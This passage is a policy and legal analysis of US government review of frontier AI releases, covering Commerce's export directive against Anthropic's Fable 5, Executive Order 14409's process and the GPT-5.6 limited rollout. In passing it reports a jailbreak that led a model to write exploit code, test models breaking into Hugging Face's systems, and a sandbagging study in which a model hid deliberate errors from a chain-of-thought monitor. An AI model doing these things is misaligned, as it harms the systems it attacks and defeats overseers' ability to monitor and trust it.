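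In another part of the same post, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The court called this part "a close call", because a formal designation followed a few days later, and left the point undecided. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it is useful to anyone who receives an informal command because, under its reasoning, officials cannot escape review just by using a casual medium or by arguing afterwards that the command exceeded their powers.

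A Commerce export directive could meet both *Bennett* conditions and still be out of reach of an ordinary APA suit. Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the export-control statute, the APA's judicial review provisions do not apply to export-control functions, apart from narrow exceptions. An AI developer challenging the directive would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its statute. The second argument is hard to win. Anthropic won most of its claims in August but lost one of this type.

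### The Commerce directive of June 12

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners who used it for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

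The government began with a request. An administration official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. By the five-question test, Anthropic was free to refuse until the administration imposed those controls.

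This changed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, when Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which begins "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic needed this licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply.

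Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. As Lawfare explained, the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. Commerce has often used such letters for semiconductors, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions ones to Nvidia about sales to China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, a former government lawyer wrote that the tool was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

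Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.
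- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, among them China and Russia.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. Both had seen the letter, so Lutnick most likely named the type of risk that the regulation requires but gave no supporting facts. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter lacked specific details and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

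### Why both models went offline for everyone

The letter did not order a shutdown. Anthropic's foreign employees could no longer use the models, but the terms allowed the company to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents. However, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and no time to build one. A customer with an American address and credit card could still be a foreign national, and each mistake could have counted as an unlicensed export. The company disabled both models for all customers that night.

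Anyone assessing an order should therefore consider what compliance would involve as well as what the order requires. A narrow ban can have the effect of a total one if the company cannot identify the people the ban covers.

The directive also shows how little a developer can rely on an informal approval. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved its deployment. If this is right, the approval lasted three days. It had no statutory basis, so it gave Anthropic no legal protection when another part of the government decided otherwise.

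Anthropic complied but argued that the response was disproportionate. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A senior government official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That concern applies to any model this capable rather than to one jailbreak, which may explain why Anthropic's technical rebuttal did not end the matter at once.

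Commerce gave its fullest public account a month later. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce could therefore cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users with less interagency review than many single shipments receive.

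### Was the directive lawful?

The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

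*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, takes the argument further. Under the regulations, a "deemed export" inside the United States requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers but not its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of using. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export.

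The military-intelligence rule also fits the letter poorly, because the rule concerns certain countries while the letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Lawfare was a little less critical of Commerce and found "at least a facially plausible legal framework".

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, took these doubts to court on June 23, asking a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to vacate. House members had also written to Lutnick on June 18, calling the action an apparently significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

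The directive was still an order rather than a request. A company that disobeys an order because its lawyers think it is invalid risks prosecution if they are wrong. Anthropic thought the directive was mistaken, but called it a "legal directive" and obeyed within hours.

### How Commerce lifted the controls

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating and changing its safeguards. Its technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

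On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For those 18 days in June, Anthropic was therefore subject to a true licensing regime, which Commerce had created for one company by letter.

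Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. But his letter had conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Anthropic had also committed to detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

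Anthropic has publicly promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models. Such access is voluntary for every developer under Executive Order 14409, but if officials counted it among the commitments in the June 30 letter, Anthropic could face new export controls for withholding it. A developer that settles a dispute with an agency should therefore find out which of its promises the agency regards as conditions.

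### What a true approval looks like

In May, Kevin Hassett proposed that AI models should go through something like drug approval, a system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also runs for medical devices. A company that wants to sell a new high-risk device, such as a replacement heart valve, generally needs the FDA's premarket approval first. This system has four features that AI review lacks.

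A binding approval requirement rests on a statute. For example, section 515 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 1976, requires premarket approval for certain medical devices. If a company sells one of these devices without approval, the government can seize it, seek an injunction or prosecute. No equivalent statute covers frontier AI models.

The FDA's criteria for approving a medical device are public. The company must show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and FDA regulations list what the application must contain. If the agency refuses approval, it must, where practicable, tell the company what would make the application approvable. By contrast, the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the August framework was still unpublished in September. A developer that has never seen the threshold can prepare for it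 only by asking the government to test the model.

The FDA also has a statutory deadline of 180 days to decide, although the review often takes longer, partly because major changes to an application extend the deadline. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 instead limit how long the government may have early access, and they do not oblige anyone to reach a decision. A developer that hears nothing from the government may release its model, whereas a company may not sell its device if the FDA has not answered.

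Finally, a company can appeal an FDA refusal, first within the agency and then, once the refusal is final, to a federal court of appeals. The executive order provides for no refusal that a company could appeal, and section 5(c) rules out any suit that relies on the order itself.

A system like this would be slower than a 30-day look at a model, and perhaps too slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks, but developers would know their legal position. Hours after losing two products to a private letter, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

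The table applies the five questions to an invitation under the voluntary framework, the GPT-5.6 request, the Commerce directive and the approval of a medical device.

| Question | Invitation to submit a model | GPT-5.6 request | Commerce directive | Device approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed it? | An agency official, if anyone | No signed document is public; Axios named OSTP and ONCD | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | The FDA, under power from Congress |
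| Which statute or regulation does it cite? | At most Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies only | None known | Export Control Reform Act, section 4817(b)(1); Export Administration Regulations, section 744.22(b) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 515 |
| What does it command? | Nothing; it offers a review before release | Nothing; officials asked OpenAI to start with a limited release | Get a licence before any foreign national has access | Get approval before selling the device |
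| What penalty follows refusal? | None in law | None known | Criminal and civil penalties | Seizure, injunction or prosecution for selling without approval |
| Can the company appeal? | Nothing to appeal; it can decline | Nothing to appeal; in law it could decline | Doubtful, since the APA's review provisions mostly do not apply | Yes, within the FDA and then in a federal court of appeals |

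## How to bring a model to the government for review

Executive Order 14409 outlines a six-step process, from a developer's first enquiry to the model's release, and the developer may stop at any step. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, leaves most of the working details to the August framework. The White House had not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. Outsiders know about its contents only from people who attended briefings.

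| Step | Who decides | Science adviser's part under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the model counts as covered | The developer, which may choose not to ask | None |
| Benchmark and determination | The NSA director | The director consults him |
| Early access for up to 30 days | The developer, on terms it agrees with the government | None |
| Protection of secrets and intellectual property | The developer and the government, by agreement | None |
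| Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government together | None |
| Release | The developer | None |

Kratsios, as science adviser, therefore has a formal role in only one step. A developer may still meet OSTP staff during other steps, because the framework reportedly involves officials from several offices.

### Asking whether a model counts as covered

A developer can ask while the model is still in development, but the order names no office to receive the question and sets no deadline for an answer. A company with a CAISI testing agreement already has contacts who could pass the question on. For others, the most likely place to start is ONCD. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that ONCD met the companies about the framework in August. The developer should ask for one named contact and a list of the offices that will see the model.

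*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, advises developers to assess their own models' cyber capabilities and consider which staff need security clearances. Clearances can take months, so a company that starts the process only after finishing a model has probably started too late.

Before the framework existed, Levi and colleagues predicted that a developer that never asks for a review might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as a trusted partner.

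### The benchmark and the NSA director's determination

Examiners next measure the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot prepare for it or check the examiners' work.

Secrecy also has a technical advantage. Public tests lose value once their contents get into the data that developers use for training, a problem that a secret benchmark largely avoids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model that the company released in September, describes an example. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI concluded that such prior exposure might have inflated the results.

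The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could receive detailed results or only a yes or no. It should find out which before it hands over the model, because a yes or no would not help its engineers fix any problems.

The NSA director then makes the determination, after consulting Kratsios and others. Only at this point does a developer have a procedural reason to contact Kratsios, the science adviser. A developer that thinks the examiners have misjudged its model, for instance by treating skill at finding flaws as skill at exploiting them, can send his staff a short technical note before the decision, though he does not have to pass it on.

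Designation as a covered frontier model is a finding about what the model can do. It does not mean that the model is unsafe to release, since good safeguards can make a very capable model hard to misuse. Once a model is designated, the process can move on to early access and the choice of partners.

### Thirty days before the partners, not the public

Under the order, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access.

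Many news reports count the 30 days from the public release instead. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does so, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before models reach the public. The choice of date makes no difference if everyone gets the model on the same day, but developers often give their most capable hacking models to selected organisations first, and the public may wait weeks.

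Take an invented developer that plans to give its model to partners on Monday, March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 5. Its calendar might look like this:

- **Early December 2026:** The developer asks whether the model counts as covered and starts negotiating the terms of access.
- **Mid-January 2027:** The NSA director makes the determination.
- **January 30:** Access can open under the framework, and no earlier. This is a Saturday, so the examiners probably start on February 1.
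- **March 1:** The partners get the model and the government's head start ends.
- **April 5:** The developer releases the model to the public.

A policy lead who counted back from April 5 would give the government access on March 6, five days after the partners started using the model. By then, the government could no longer influence who got it first or warn the developer before the model was shared outside the company.

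The 30-day window from January 30 to March 1 contains only 19 federal working days, excluding weekends and Presidents' Day on February 15. The 30 days are also a maximum. If the determination came as late as February 12, the developer could keep its March 1 date and give the government 17 days, because the order doesn't require it to postpone.

Two gaps in the order's wording could disrupt this schedule. First, the order provides for early access to covered frontier models, which implies that the determination comes first. But examiners need some access to run the benchmark, and it is unclear whether that time counts towards the 30 days. Second, the order does not define "trusted partner". Before Astra's launch, OpenAI gave versions of the model to outside testers, including the security company Irregular. If such testers counted as trusted partners, the government's 30 days would have to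 come before their work, probably weeks earlier than the developer expected. The more natural reading is that testing a model is different from receiving its release, but a developer should get the government to confirm this in writing.

### Protecting secrets and intellectual property

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A developer cannot enforce these requirements in court on the basis of the order alone, so it should put them in a signed agreement before anyone gets access to the model.

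The agreement should settle where the model runs. Examiners can have "access" to a model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy of the weights. But they might then have to send classified test questions through a commercial system, where company staff could read them. The NSA may therefore prefer to run the model on its own network, which would put the weights, the company's most valuable asset, on a system the company does not control. Axios reported in August that models under review would stay in high-security environments, but not whether these would belong to the government or the developer.

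Limits on use matter as much as secrecy, because the NSA could have its own uses for a model that finds unknown software flaws. The review itself could uncover such flaws. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra found and used two, which the company then began reporting to the software's maintainers. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep such flaws secret. The agreement should state whether officials may use the model only for evaluation, what outputs they may keep, and who reports any flaws the model finds.

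### Choosing trusted partners and releasing the model

A developer can "collaborate" with the government to choose which organisations get early access. The order gives neither side a veto. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, so officials will probably suggest some organisations like these.

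The developer should bring its own list of trusted users. OpenAI already vets organisations and individuals through Daybreak, its programme for defensive security work. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards, to vetted individuals and organisations. Through programmes like these, a developer builds a record of whom it trusts and why, which it can show to officials who propose adding or removing a name.

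Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are choosing partners fairly. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He does not allege that this has happened. A developer can reduce the risk by writing down its selection criteria, applying them to every potential partner and recording which ones officials proposed.

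Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners under the order, and in October Conner still listed sharing models with them as an open question. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its launch, so the American review did not prevent a close ally from testing that model. But that testing does not necessarily make the institute a trusted partner in the order's sense.

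The developer alone decides on the release, and officials who want a later or narrower one have to ask for it.

### What the August framework reportedly adds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*. On August 3 a White House official told CBS News that the framework was final, and on August 4 the White House held staff-level meetings to explain it to the industry.

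Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the preview, according to Forlini. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google, but one of her sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers largely missed the preview. Some attendees thought officials had given little guidance, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

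The points below are reported, not published. They come mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios, and Nolan gives a broadly similar account.

- The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks.
- It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- During the 30-day review, "employees" would have limited access to the model.
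- The model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, not a single office.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

The reported definition does not match the one in the order, which is based only on cyber capability. "National security risks" could also include help with biological or nuclear weapons, and "state of the art" compares a model with its rivals rather than with a fixed threshold. Perhaps the framework's description is meant to tell companies who should come forward, while the benchmark still determines which models are covered. If the description replaced the benchmark, a model with modest hacking ability could be covered. A developer in doubt can ask officials which test they are applying.

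The limit on employees is also ambiguous. Nolan infers that it applies to the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examined it. That would be a serious burden, because AI companies use their unreleased models for their own research and coding, and engineers would need access to fix whatever the examiners found. It would also address a real danger from unreleased models. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in internal testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But "employees" could instead mean the government staff who handle the model, which would fit the order's requirement for protection against insider risk. The two readings would burden the developer very differently, so it should settle which one applies before agreeing to a start date.

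Neither Axios nor Nolan mentions any rule on A/B tests, in which a developer shows different versions of a model to different users and compares the results. Developers should not assume they may run such tests on an unreleased model during the window, because a test on the general public could look much like a release.

### The exclusion of open models

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download and modify. This is among its better-supported details, because Axios and Politico each had several sources for it. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) relied on three people familiar with the policy. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exclusion may not last, because the Daily Signal reported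 that officials told the industry on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The exclusion of open models is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after its launch or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

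The best argument for excluding open models is that they do not yet match the advanced capabilities of the top American models, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note. Nolan points out that the exclusion covers the releases that most worry Washington, those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But the review is voluntary, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to show their models to the NSA, so including open models might slow down only American open models.

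American developers of open models disagree about whether being excluded from review helps them. Avoiding a month of review could help them catch up with the leaders, but customers might come to prefer closed models that they think of as "government-approved", even though the review does not approve models. Some companies do not know whether they are eligible to submit a model. Every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights, so a company that plans an open release should ask whether the exclusion depends on the model's current state or on the company's plans.

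### How the framework relates to CAISI's agreements

CAISI's separate agreements with developers predate the order, which does not mention CAISI. A CAISI test therefore does not replace the NSA director's determination, and the 30-day limit does not apply to CAISI, which may see a model earlier. In practice the two reviews could overlap, with the same people asking a developer's engineers for the same model twice. A developer should ask whether one round of testing can serve both purposes and whether CAISI will pass its results to the NSA. Otherwise two parts of the government may test different versions and reach different conclusions.

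### How early to come

Officials' preference for near-final models makes sense because the results then apply to the product customers will get. But a late review leaves little time to act on the findings. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive describes weeks of discussion with senior officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6 but does not say what the company changed. A developer that has already announced its launch date would have little room to make such changes.

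If a developer submits a model early, further training may improve the model's hacking skills, so a determination made in December could be wrong by March. More people would also know about an unreleased product for longer.

It is usually better for a developer to talk to the government early and wait to hand over the model. The order allows a developer to ask during development whether its model is covered and to save full access for the last 30 days. The developer can agree on security terms and a contact months ahead, then submit a version it does not expect to change much.

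Even thorough testing before launch does not protect a developer from later government action. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had worked on Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch. These groups and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Commerce still imposed its controls because of a much narrower technique.

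### Which version to share

A developer usually has several versions of a finished model. The one customers use refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters block some of its answers. For testing, developers may also make a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses.

Examiners who see only the customer version may underestimate what the model can do. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra scored about 63% on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the experts' score of 80% as its warning level, and Astra exceeded it only when refusals were counted as correct.

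If a developer shares only the helpful-only version, officials may judge the product by abilities that no ordinary customer will have, and ask for limits that the safeguards have already made unnecessary. That version would also do the most damage if someone stole it.

For Astra's biological tests, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit research group, an ordinary pre-release version and a helpful-only version to measure ability, and two configurations with safeguards to see what the safeguards blocked. This is a sensible approach for a government review too. The developer should label each version clearly and tell the examiners about any changes it makes after handover.

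### What to withhold

A developer can reasonably withhold customer data, business plans and training data, because examiners do not need them to measure hacking ability. Deciding whether to share the model's reasoning is harder. Models like Astra write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often hide it from users because competitors could learn from it.

Without that record, however, examiners may misread a test. OpenAI reports that the UK institute was missing up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. It also had limited time and could not finish testing how easily Astra could escape monitoring when acting as an agent.

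A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This means that a low score from a very capable model needs checking, and that reading the chain of thought may not be enough. Examiners would also want to see the model's actions and the developer's own test results. The result is not evidence that Astra would cheat in a government test, because it was following instructions.

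A known weakness is probably the worst thing for a developer to withhold. An outside researcher might find it within days of launch, and officials would then hear about it from someone else.

### Government review of launches since August 2026

Officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman calls the review a "productive process" and says it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He does not say which offices took part, what they found or how long they had the model.

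The dates only loosely limit how long officials could have reviewed Astra. It went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on September 3, exactly 30 days after the August 4 meeting, so a full window under the finished framework was just possible. Officials may have started earlier. Semafor reported that Altman was due in Washington in late July to brief them on OpenAI's "latest advanced model". That could have been Astra, since GPT-5.6 had been on general release since July 9, but a briefing doesn't necessarily include access to the model.

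Astra's release was delayed, apparently by OpenAI's own safety testing rather than by the government's review. The company slowed the release to add tests after finding that the model might reach "critical", the top level of cyber capability on its own scale, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the first week of August, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI had announced a slower rollout for its next model, as Coleman noted. The extra weeks gave officials time to examine the model, so the review may have added little or no delay. Most paying customers waited only a few days longer than the Daybreak organisations.

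If a launch document does not mention a government review, that is only weak evidence that no review took place. American officials reviewed Astra, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, does not mention a government review. In the system card's accounts of outside tests of Astra's biological skills, cyber skills and openness to monitoring, OpenAI credits SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute but does not mention the American review.

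The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which followed in the autumn. Altman's confirmation covers GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. The developers' agreements and past practice gave good reason to expect government access to all three models, but they don't show whether officials examined a particular model, for how long, or whether its launch date changed as a result. All three developers had testing agreements with CAISI, and Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access after the Commerce directive. According to Forlini, Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

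GPT-6.2 Astra also raises the question of whether an updated version of a covered model needs a new determination, which the order does not answer. Requiring one for every update could keep a company that releases updates every two months in review for half the year. But if updates were always exempt, a large jump in hacking ability could go unexamined because the developer had labeled the new version a minor update. Until the government publishes a rule, a developer could reasonably request a new determination whenever its own cyber tests show a marked improvement, and record in the system card which agency tested which version and on what dates.

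## How to handle a request to limit a release: the case of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is the only documented case in which reporters have named OSTP as a source of a request to limit a particular model. OpenAI accepted the request, gave about 20 organisations access on June 26, 2026, and released the model to everyone on July 9. The outcome was mild compared with the Commerce directive that had taken two of Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. Nobody has published the request, and it is still unclear what OpenAI had to do to satisfy the officials who made it.

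### Before the request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the flagship, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the smallest and fastest.

OpenAI talked to officials early. Reuters reported that it attended ONCD's May 19 briefing on the planned executive order, and a source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on June 12. White House staff had been able to preview what the model could do. Four private firms had been trying to break the model's safeguards since June 3, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

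Officials were worried about hacking. A source told CNN's Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that OpenAI and the administration both regarded the model as "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. Published test results give this worry some support. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside. But while Sol found bugs and pieces of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated its cyber capability as "High", one level below "Critical".

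Briefing officials early on a model's abilities lets them ask for limits before anyone outside the company has used it. Despite this drawback, it was probably the better choice, because withdrawing a model after launch breaks products that customers have already built, which is worse than disappointing them with a limited release.

### June 24 and 25: a staff meeting, a call and a memo

On Wednesday, June 24, Sam Altman told employees at a question-and-answer session that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. The Information first reported the plan, citing two people. One of them said Altman had presented the limited preview as the quickest route to a wide release.

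Altman also spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that day. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays The Information's reporting, says OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release, and Lutnick called to warn the company against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies. Techopedia says the warning was about a public release.

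The difference matters because, if The Decoder is right, even the limited preview needed agreement from more agencies. The preview started two days later. Perhaps the agencies agreed quickly, or Lutnick meant the wider launch. None of these accounts quotes him.

Either way, two White House offices had reportedly made one request, and a cabinet secretary then asked for more. Gold reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was directing policy. A developer that hears from OSTP should immediately ask which other officials it has to satisfy, and try to get one official to speak for all of them.

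On Thursday, June 25, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". He added that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". Employees learned that 20 partners would get access, with Amazon's Bedrock platform as one route, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz.

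The memo reached the press the same day, and most of the coverage included the phrase "customer by customer". Companies in this position should assume that whatever they tell staff about a government request will become the public account of it.

### June 26: the limited preview

OpenAI opened the preview on Friday, June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. It said it was limiting the preview, at the government's request, to a few chosen partners whose "participation has been shared with the government". The partners could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, but not through ChatGPT.

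OpenAI said in the same post that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly. It wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that this uncertainty was part of why it had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release". So OpenAI might have staged the launch to some extent without any request. But Altman told his staff that the government's request was the reason, and it seems unlikely that the company would have complained so openly about a plan it had wanted anyway.

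The post did not name the offices that made the request, and it gave no date or condition for ending the preview beyond "the coming weeks".

### How good the evidence for OSTP's part is

Most of what has been written about OSTP's role is based on reporting by Axios and The Information. Axios, citing one unnamed source, reported that ONCD and OSTP asked OpenAI to limit the rollout. The Information reported, in The Decoder's paraphrase, that the push for a phased release "came out of talks" with the two offices. Quartz states as fact that both offices were behind the request but cites no source of its own, so it adds no further evidence.

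The two original reports appeared on the same day and could rely on the same source. They also describe slightly different events. If ONCD and OSTP "asked", they wanted a limit and OpenAI complied. If the limit resulted from talks, OpenAI may have offered a staged release to avoid something worse.

On-the-record statements confirm much less. OpenAI wrote only of "the U.S. government". The White House told reporters that it was collaborating with AI labs on "shared approaches", which neither confirms nor denies anything about OSTP. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a July 9 interview that he had enjoyed working with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (transcript in CNBC, 2026). Cairncross runs ONCD, so Altman has publicly confirmed that the head of one of the two offices took part. Altman did not mention Michael Kratsios or anyone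 else from OSTP.

The omission is only weak evidence against OSTP's involvement, because chief executives tend to thank the most senior people they met, and OSTP's staff may have dealt with lower-ranking people at OpenAI.

OSTP probably took part in the talks that led to the limited preview. It is less certain that OSTP itself asked for the limit, and nothing suggests that it led the effort. The accounts do not identify who at OSTP contacted OpenAI, how they did so, or whether Kratsios knew in advance. A message from the director would have carried weight because he can go to the President, whereas one from a civil servant on loan to the office might have been little more than an opinion.

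### Did the government approve each customer?

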